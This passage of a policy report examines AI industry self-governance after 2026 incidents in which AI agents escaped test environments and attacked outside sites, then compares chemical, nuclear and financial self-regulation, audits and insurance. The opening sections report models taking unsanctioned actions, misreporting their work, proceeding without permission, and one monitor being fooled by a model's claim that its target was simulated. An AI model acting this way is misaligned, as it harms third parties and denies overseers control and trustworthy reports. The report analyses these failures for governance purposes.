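The two-week pause was about a third as long as the 45-day review in Senator Warner's bill, and it covered only one stage of training. The lasting changes may be a bigger burden for OpenAI. It now requires monitoring whenever its more powerful models use tools during tests or reinforcement learning, which is close to what the two employees had wanted. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

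Anthropic hardened its test environments, added monitoring and set requirements for its testing partners. It also checked whether its new monitors would have caught the earlier cases. One type of monitor would have missed the case involving harmful software, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the target was simulated.

OpenAI also applied its safety framework to Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed Astra's development on 7 August because it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level that requires safeguards during development. The framework worked as written, but the delay was short, and by 9 September Blumenthal was calling GPT-6 Astra the company's newest model. OpenAI's own tests had found that Astra's written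 reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour, which weakens the kind of monitoring OpenAI had just expanded.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But OpenAI's head of safety systems told Zeff (2026) that it was less honest about what it had done and went ahead without asking permission. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff described the decision as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

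The decision is the best example here of a company giving up something valuable without being ordered to. It is limited evidence of self-governance, though, because a model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny, and its president signed the White House Accord the next day. We would learn more from how a company handled a model that customers badly wanted but that failed a test they didn't care about.

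### How much credit do the companies deserve?

Supporters of self-governance can fairly say that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed embarrassing failures, slowed some of their work and paid for better safeguards, all without being forced to. OpenAI's announcement also led Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic then urged other companies to do the same.

Critics can point out that four of the richest AI companies made similar mistakes within months of one another. By early December, no federal agency had announced a penalty for any of them, although the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Hacking law may not cover these cases. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins said that the offence requires knowingly hacking a site, and OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face. Senator Van Hollen welcomed the decision to shelve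 GPT-6.1 Astra but said that without mandatory standards "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing".

The critics are right about prevention and detection, which matter most. A company can't disclose what it hasn't noticed, and a more capable model could do far more damage in the week OpenAI took to notice. The supporters have the stronger case on what happened afterwards, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. But the FTC subpoenaed these two companies, which had published detailed accounts of their failures, and a rival might conclude that it is safer to say little.

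Models also took unsanctioned actions in government tests. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 such actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the models internet access. Moving the tests from companies to a regulator would not by itself have kept the models contained.

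### Incidents that nobody has reported

We can't tell from these cases how common such incidents are or which company has the most. OpenAI has disclosed more than any rival, over a dozen by 杨's count. That may be because it has the weakest controls, or because it searched harder and had more outsiders looking. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, blamed the company for poor security and sloppy training but thought other companies were not much better.

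The number of cases a company reports also depends on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic would have reported three cases instead of four if it had stopped after its first review. A company that checked fewer records, or none, could honestly report no cases.

Outsiders can fill only some of the gaps. They found the extra websites and the attempt on the Department of Education because the agents had left traces on the open web. They would have had little chance of finding an intrusion into a private network that the network's owner had missed. A year without reported incidents would therefore be weak evidence that the new safeguards work, unless independent investigators could examine the companies' test records.

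## When has an industry policed itself successfully?

The AI companies whose agents escaped in 2026 were all competing to release similar products. A company that takes more care than its rivals spends more time and money, and may lose customers to them. An industry can try to solve this problem by agreeing on common rules and enforcing them on its own members. Chemical makers, nuclear power companies and stockbrokers have all tried this, with very different results.

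### Why a company finds it hard to hold back alone

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another, can describe the problem simply. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to test a new AI model carefully or rush it out. The first number in each cell is A's profit and the second is B's, in arbitrary units.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
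| A rushes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A earns 3 by being careful and 5 by rushing. If B rushes, A earns 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both rush and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Companies release many models, so they can punish each other later. Suppose each company stays careful until the other rushes, and then rushes for ever. Let *w* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a company places on the next round compared with the present one. Staying careful is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). Rushing is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Care pays at least as well as rushing if:

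*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

For example, at a weight of 0.8, care is worth 15 and rushing 9. At 0.3, care is worth about 4.3 and rushing about 5.4, so the agreement collapses.

This result assumes that each company sees immediately when the other has rushed. If a company has a probability *q* of catching its rival in each round, the required weight rises to 1/(1 + *q*). With a one-in-four chance of detection, it is 0.8 instead of 0.5. Skipped safety tests are easy to hide, and in 2026 the AI companies were slow to notice even their own failures.

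New entrants cause a different problem. Suppose a third company never joined the agreement and always rushes, so that any careful company earns 0 and any company that rushes earns 1. The original two companies can't threaten the newcomer with anything worse than what it already expects, and they now lose by being careful. Anthropic gave much the same reason in February 2026 for dropping its unconditional promise to hold back.

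A winner-takes-all prize also undermines the agreement. If rushing alone earned 20 instead of 5, the required weight would be 17/19, or about 0.89. The contest might also end before anyone could retaliate. A company that gives later profits a weight of 0.9, but thinks there is only an even chance that the race will still be open in the next round, has an effective weight of 0.45, so it will rush. Anyone who thinks the first company to reach superintelligence will win permanently should therefore have little faith in agreements among the competitors.

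These payoffs are invented, and the real ones may favor caution more. A chief executive who thinks a rushed model could cause a catastrophe might value rushing alone at 2 instead of 5. Each company would then prefer to be careful as long as it trusted the other to be careful too, and the main task would be to build that trust.

An outside authority could also change the payoffs by fining those who rush. If it caught every offender, a fine of more than 2 would make care the better choice even in a single round. If it caught only a quarter of them, the fine would have to exceed 8.

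### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main US trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to take part.

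The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and transport. The codes required a company to work on reducing its waste, for example, but let it choose its own target. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but a decade later it had not expelled any.

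King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the emissions reports that federal law requires factories to file, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility with others of its size in the same line of business.

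Members tended to pollute more than comparable companies, and they did not cut their pollution faster. In one analysis they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so members could point to real progress even though non-members had made at least as much.

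*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discussed three problems that make self-regulation programmes struggle, and Responsible Care was vulnerable to all of them. Poor performers may join to improve their image (adverse selection), members may neglect the rules when nobody checks (moral hazard), and outsiders may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding).

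But dirty companies might also join because they want help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticised King and Lenox's work partly for this reason in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of their study. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, Dow might join because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey. Its Louisiana plant would then be in the programme too, although the pressure gave that plant no direct reason to change its pollution.

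*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used this method to study 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to almost four years of that decline. The estimate depends on the assumption that companies don't carry improvements from one plant to another. Even so, neither pair of researchers found any sign that the programme had reduced pollution on average.

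The same two economists found that it did reduce accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a drop of 69.3%. A different statistical method gave a reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants, which would still have saved about $180 million a year. The results for accidents and pollution probably differ because an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and can kill its own workers, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

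If AI companies behave similarly, they will cooperate best on dangers that would hurt them directly, such as theft of their model weights, and less reliably on dangers to others, such as a model that helps a customer attack somebody.

Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Certification may have come too late to add much to the earlier reduction in accidents, but these results still give reason to doubt that audits alone can make up for weak rules,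 including those in the White House Accord.

The programme still exists, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that its members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. The figure has the same weakness as the industry's earlier claims, because it does not compare members with other companies.

### The nuclear operators' institute

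The nuclear industry did much better. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies.

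At that time, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks there and another three or four weeks on preparation and review. Some were permanent INPO staff, and others were on loan from rival operators, never from the company under inspection. INPO paid its own staff industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

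INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant a shutdown. Once a year its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and read out every grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. The industry's own insurer also charged plants with bad grades higher premiums, and a company that left INPO risked losing its insurance.

The peer pressure worked partly because a government regulator backed it. In the mid-1980s, INPO inspectors repeatedly found serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees had been sleeping on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the owner's response and kept pressing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel condemned the owner's plan to reopen it, and several top executives lost their jobs. After that, other chief executives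 knew that a bad report could end their careers.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main history of the institute, the political scientist Joseph Rees draws on well over a hundred interviews and credits INPO with much of the industry's transformation. The operators were "hostages" because one company's accident could turn the public against all of them. The National Commission also thought INPO had helped, and noted that emergency reactor shutdowns had become much rarer and that collective radiation accident rates had fallen to a sixth of their 1980s level.

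This is weaker evidence than the research on Responsible Care. Every operator joined INPO at about the same time, so there was no group of non-members to compare them with. Government also became stricter after the accident, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out. The NRC may have contributed as much to the improvement as INPO did, and the combination probably mattered most. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has also questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

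### Stockbrokers and the government

Self-regulation in American finance began with an agreement that mainly served the brokers. *Between Contract and Command* (2026), a law review article, traces it to the Buttonwood Agreement of 1792, in which 24 New York stockbrokers promised to favour one another and never charge less than a minimum commission. The New York Stock Exchange kept fixed commissions until 1975. Because competitors who can agree to be careful can also agree to overcharge, competition law limits how far an industry can punish members that break an agreement.

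The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Unlike the chemical association, it punishes members regularly. FINRA's *Key Statistics* show that between 2020 and 2024 it expelled 19 firms, barred 1,102 people from the industry, and ordered about $402 million in fines and repayment of illegal profits. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported a law firm's count of $154 million in total sanctions in 2025, up 77% from 2024, although the number of cases fell by 22%.

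Penalties show that FINRA is active, but they don't measure how many offences it prevents or misses. Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme for decades while his firm belonged to FINRA and its predecessor. The SEC also missed it, despite having received detailed warnings about him.

FINRA's power comes from the government. The law requires nearly every firm that trades securities to join, so a firm that FINRA expels has to leave the business. For that reason, a federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that FINRA could not expel Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the decision, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body can't hold such power without government review. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, which left FINRA's structure intact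 but open to later challenges, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025).

The SEC has overseen a lasting system with compulsory membership, but a voluntary programme it started in 2004 failed within four years. The programme let large investment banks assess much of their own risk. Congress had given the SEC no clear authority over the banks' parent companies, so it relied on their consent. Several of the banks, including Bear Stearns, badly underestimated what a fall in house prices would do to them. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

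### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

These cases suggest five conditions that help an industry police itself. INPO met all five. FINRA lacks some of them, since its thousands of members share little more than a reputation, but strong legal backing can apparently make up for this.

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | FINRA | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
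| Regulator in the background | Enforced pollution law, but not the codes | Can shut a plant | Reviews rules and penalties | States can fine, but can't stop a release |
| Shared liability | Reputation | Reputation, insurance and accident costs | Mostly reputation | Mostly reputation |
| Few firms | 130 to 160 members | 26 operators | Thousands | A handful of leaders, with others close behind |
| Visible breaches | Public emissions data, but self-graded codes | Inspections every two years | Trading records and customer complaints | Partly, and often late |
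| Power to expel | Unused | Backed by the insurer | Ends a firm's business | None |

**A regulator in the background.** Companies seem more likely to keep promises to police themselves when regulators are watching. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial sites that had promised to police their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. The sites were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because they had only wanted to escape the threat. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

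State attorneys general and the FTC are among the officials watching AI companies, but no American official could have acted on a damning report about an unreleased model as the NRC acted at Peach Bottom. Short and Toffel's result also raises doubts about the White House Accord, which the companies signed when Congress was threatening to regulate them. If they signed mainly to reduce that threat, they have less reason to keep their promises.

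A company's past conduct also matters. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that sites that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, but the evidence was strong only for sites with clean records. Regulators generally inspected self-policing sites less often. If a government relaxed its scrutiny of every AI company that signed an accord, it would therefore be too lenient with the companies that most needed watching.

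Nuclear operators had strong financial reasons to care about one another's safety. They jointly owned an insurer, and federal law requires them all to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than its own insurance covers. AI companies have no similar arrangement. They do share a reputation, and a catastrophe at one could bring strict rules for all. But a smaller failure at OpenAI might send customers to Anthropic or Google, which gives those companies little reason to help OpenAI prevent it.

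Self-regulation is easier in an industry with **few firms**, and frontier AI looks promising on this count because the accord needed only six companies to cover most of the American leaders. But the number of signatories matters less than the number of competitors that could take their customers. Chinese developers are only about three to five months behind, and no American industry body could make them join. FINRA does enforce rules across a large industry, but only because the law requires firms to join.

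**Visible breaches.** Researchers could judge Responsible Care because federal law required both members and non-members to report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. For now, AI is one of those industries. State incident reports could eventually supply some data, but the laws define a reportable incident so narrowly that most failures would go unreported. Inspectors who visited every two years, as INPO's did, would also miss several generations of models.

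**The power to expel.** The accord does not let its signatories punish or expel a member. Even if it did, an expelled company could keep training and selling models. Expulsion works when members lose something they need, such as insurance or permission to trade. For an AI company, that might be access to advanced chips, cloud computing or government contracts. But private suppliers that jointly cut off a competitor could face an antitrust lawsuit.

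Frontier AI therefore meets one condition fairly well and the others partly or not at all. It currently resembles Responsible Care more than INPO. The companies joined because they feared for their industry's reputation, they choose much of what they promise, and nobody can expel them.

### How far do these comparisons hold?

Supporters of self-governance could object that AI is still at an early stage. Nuclear operators were also fragmented before Three Mile Island, when each company behaved like an "island unto itself", and they founded INPO within nine months of the accident. The AI companies also reacted quickly, signing their accord about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the nuclear companies created a permanent institution with its own inspectors, while each AI company promised to hire its own auditor.

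AI companies may also be better motivated than chemical companies were. Some of their leaders and many of their employees say they fear what the technology could do, whereas few people take a job at a chemical plant to reduce pollution. That motivation could matter a great deal inside a company, but it helps less when two companies each believe that they are the responsible one and that the world is safer if they stay ahead.

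A more serious objection is that INPO's members hardly competed with one another. Most were local monopolies whose prices the states controlled, so a company could let another's engineers inspect its reactor without giving away a commercial advantage. The National Commission thought such inspections would be harder for oil companies, which might not want rivals to see their drilling technology. OpenAI would find it much harder still to let Google's engineers examine how it trains a model. An AI inspectorate would probably have to draw its staff from outside the leading companies, where it would be difficult to find people with enough expertise.

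INPO also inspected a small number of reactor designs, at fixed sites, against practices that engineers already understood. AI developers release new models every few months and disagree about how to test them. An AI inspectorate could still check basics, such as whether a test environment has an open internet connection. It would struggle more to judge whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere.

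A good safety record can mislead when disasters are rare. In 2011 the National Commission praised American aviation for "sharing" experts with the government. Engineers on Boeing's payroll could approve technical data on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators concluded that the agency had delegated too much of its oversight to the company.

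## Can auditors, insurers and standards bodies do a regulator's work?

The Boeing engineers were approving their own employer's work, a conflict of interest that outsiders can avoid, at least in principle. An auditor can inspect an AI company, an insurer can charge it more for taking risks, and a standards body can define what a careful company does. An AI company can hire an auditor or buy insurance without waiting for Congress, but it can usually refuse both.

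### What an audit can find

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits of frontier AI companies, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The Decoder reported that the institute had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

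In the institute's main proposal, outside auditors use confidential information to check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides these audits into four levels. At each higher level, auditors see more and rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
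|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, with test access to one AI system and a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models |
| 2 | Months, with internal records, staff interviews and a partial view inside the models | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample, long-running concealment |
| 3 | Years, with full access to models, records and staff | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware |
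| 4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Auditors can already work at level 1. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. They recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 if investment began soon.

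The cost estimates are very uncertain, but even several million dollars a year would be a small expense for the largest developers. Getting enough access to the models is a harder problem. In late 2025, most outside evaluators could only send prompts to a model, as an ordinary user can. The few with better access worked under confidential contracts negotiated separately with each company.

An auditor with narrow access can assess one model correctly and still mislead people about the company, because a developer runs many models at once, including internal versions with fewer safeguards. The developer can also change the filters or tools around a model the day after the audit ends.

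A level 1 auditor who spent three weeks testing a finished model would probably have missed the cause of OpenAI's failures in 2026, because the weakness was in how the company monitored its own tests. A level 2 auditor would have interviewed security staff and might have met the two employees who had already warned executives.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that hires its own auditor can replace one that reports problems. Suppose an auditor earns $200,000 a year in profit from a client it hopes to keep for five more years. An honest report that ends the relationship costs the auditor $1 million. If someone rechecks one report in five, the penalty for a dishonest report has to exceed $5 million to make honesty more profitable. If an outsider assigns the auditor and pays a fixed fee, the auditor loses no future business by being honest, so a much smaller penalty is enough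 to deter dishonesty.

These conflicts can be large. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts, earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, about half of it for work other than the audit.

Economists tested a reform of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Auditors and factory owners told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Taking the measurements cost more than that, so some auditors were presumably making them up.

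*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half of the plants, chosen at random, had to use a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a flat fee from a central fund. Independent technicians made unannounced visits to recheck about 20% of these auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

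Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely showed a reading within the legal limit. The new system cut that share by 80%, to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the change came from better incentives rather than better auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

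This is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives matter. But the researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so we don't know how much of the effect came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plant and how much from the rechecks. The trial also doesn't show that private auditing works without a government. Gujarat already required the audits and could close a plant that refused one or broke its pollution limits. The dirtiest plants probably cleaned up because the regulator punished extreme violations most harshly and would now hear about them.

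The same system would be harder to run for frontier AI. A technician can check a factory audit by measuring the same chimney again. A second auditor can rerun a model's tests, but can't so easily recheck a judgment that managers take safety seriously. Random assignment also requires a pool of competent auditors, and Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI.

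The paper suggests several other sources of money for audits, including insurers, an industry levy and a fund that a regulator runs. It doesn't recommend one yet, because researchers have tested so few of them. But it argues that at level 3 the money must come from someone other than the company under audit.

### What auditors judge and who reads their reports

An auditor also needs criteria to judge the company against. The audits in the White House Accord and Illinois's SB 315 mainly use the company's own controls or framework as the standard. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply the law and industry best practice as well, but they acknowledge nobody has yet written detailed, widely accepted criteria for frontier AI. Many of the companies' safety claims are too vague for an auditor to verify.

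Under the AVERI proposal, the company's board, its senior executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair, which keeps trade secrets and dangerous test questions private. But if the audit is voluntary and no regulator sees it, only the people who run the company will read the worst findings, and they may decide to do nothing, unlike in Gujarat, where the reports went to an official who could punish the plant.

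Someone also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The board inspects accounting firms and can bar them from auditing public companies. Without a statute, an equivalent body for AI could publish ratings of auditors, but it couldn't stop a company from hiring one with a poor rating.

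### Private regulators with a government licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private bodies much more responsibility. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a system that works roughly like this:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate at which a model gives useful help with chemical weapons.
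2. Private regulators develop ways to achieve that outcome and apply for a licence.
3. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the results and can withdraw a regulator's licence.

Private regulators would compete on matters such as price and convenience, which should encourage them to invent better and cheaper tests. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) stresses that regulators should not compete on how far they achieve the public goals. The government has to prevent this by setting the same goals for all of them.

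A government can judge private regulators by their results only if it can measure those results, which is difficult for rare disasters. Suppose that companies under a good private regulator have a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and companies under a bad one have a 1% chance. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years would be about 90% under the bad regulator and 99% under the good one. Officials would therefore have to judge the two by their methods, which would require much of the technical expertise that private regulators were supposed to supply.

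Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the Trump White House, proposes voluntary certification for AI developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies authorised by the government would certify them, and those certified would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

Ball worries that lawyers, doctors, teachers and other groups whose work AI threatens would lobby a central regulator to hold the technology back. He also doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator. He points out that both parties support export controls on AI chips, yet the bureau that enforces them lacks money and uses outdated computer systems.

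He argues for legal protection by comparing AI to the telephone network. People who lose money to a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks courts should not make an AI developer pay for everything its customers do with AI. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an AI developer has more control than a phone company, which can't train its network to refuse fraudulent calls. The developer can train a model to refuse many harmful requests and watch for people who keep trying.

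### California's SB 813

California considered a similar bargain in SB 813. Under the original 2025 bill, the attorney general would have licensed private certifiers. If a certified AI product injured someone, its developer could have defeated the lawsuit by pointing to the certificate, unless the misconduct was intentional.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that installs certified software in driverless cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian. Under the original bill, the pedestrian's family could not have held the company or the software's developer liable for negligence.

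The committee also feared a race to the bottom. A developer that fails one certifier's tests can go to a more lenient certifier, so strict certifiers lose clients. The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's licence but could not have changed its plan, and the bill didn't explain how the office would monitor certifiers. The bill's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including Fathom itself, were likely to qualify.

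Legislators first weakened the legal protection to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could challenge with evidence. The bill stalled in 2025, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to return with a different form of protection. Legislators later removed the presumption, as successive versions of the bill on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

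Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final bill on 9 September 2026. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. These organizations may take payment from the companies they assess if it doesn't depend on the result, so the law keeps part of the conflict of interest that the Gujarat trial removed. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

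California therefore kept the certifiers but dropped the main incentive to use them. A lenient certificate is now less dangerous because it can't block a lawsuit, but developers also have less reason to seek any certificate. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, still called it a "voluntary flexible framework" that put California in the lead, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

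Other states have been more cautious. Fathom (2026) reports that Virginia ordered a study of verification organisations in April 2026 and that Connecticut's legislature later passed a voluntary pilot programme. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act was stronger. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, CAISI would have licensed the verifiers, who would have reported violations and imminent threats to federal and state attorneys general. The attorneys general could then have gone to court.

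### What insurers will cover

An insurer bases its price on the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. If an AI company has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million loss, the expected annual loss is $1 million. The insurer might add 30% for its costs and profit and charge $1.3 million. If an audit and the repairs that followed halved the risk, the premium would fall by $650,000, slightly more than the top estimate of a level 1 audit's cost. The company would have a financial reason to hire an auditor even if no law required it.

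Fire insurers can estimate risks well because they have records of many thousands of fires, but AI insurers have only a short history, and the models change every few months. Many AI losses could also happen at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 businesses policies that each pay up to $1 million. If 1% of the businesses have separate accidents, the insurer pays at most $100 million. If all the businesses rely on the same model and one flaw harms them all, it could owe $10 billion.

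Insurers often exclude risks they can't price. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

Ball describes something similar in the 1980s, when uncertainty about lawsuits left vaccine makers, day-care centres and even town governments unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. Insurers that withdraw no longer give companies a reason to reduce the risk, though a company without cover may become more careful on its own.

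Insurers do sell specialist AI insurance, mostly to businesses that use AI. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, through the start-up Armilla, that pays for legal claims if a chatbot or other AI tool performs worse than expected. The AI Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own standard. Frontier developers have had more trouble getting insured. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower.

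### Harm that a company can't pay for

Even if insurers priced risk perfectly, a company would have too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters. Suppose a company's models have a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year. If the company can pay only $100 billion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected cost is $100 million a year, and the victims bear the rest. The company would therefore lose money by spending $500 million a year on a safeguard that eliminated the risk, even though the safeguard would leave society $500 million a year better off.

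Ordinary insurance doesn't close this gap. An insurer that sold the company a $10 billion policy would expect to pay out $10 million a year for this risk, which is 1% of the expected harm. Brundage and colleagues think it would be good for insurers to pay auditors, because insurers want accurate reports. Insurers probably do want accurate reports about the accidents they cover, but they have no financial reason to care about damage above the policy limit.

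A law could require AI companies to insure against the full trillion dollars. But the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had less than $1 trillion in capital in 2025, and they also need it to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has suggested that courts award large punitive damages when a smaller accident comes close to becoming an uninsurable disaster. In the example above, suppose that a minor accident of the same kind has a 1% chance of happening each year. An extra penalty of $90 billion for that accident would add $900 million to the company's expected cost and bring the total to $1 billion. But American courts rarely allow punitive damages of more than about nine times the actual harm, so a court that followed this guideline could not impose $90 billion for an accident that did little damage.

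### Standards for frontier AI

A clear standard would make the work of both auditors and insurers easier, and a good one can be very precise. Under Canada's toy safety rules, a sample of a doll's fabric held at 45 degrees fails the flammability test if it catches fire within one second and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Any competent laboratory should get roughly the same result.

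Hadfield and Clark contrast this with ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, choose objectives such as fairness, assess the effects of its systems and keep records. These are sensible requirements, but a company could meet all of them and still release a model that helps someone build a weapon.

Hadfield and Clark doubt that standards bodies will fill the gap in regulation, partly because some of the missing decisions are political. Engineers can agree that a steam boiler should not explode, but they have no special authority to define discrimination (Hadfield and Clark's example) or to decide how much catastrophic risk the public should accept.

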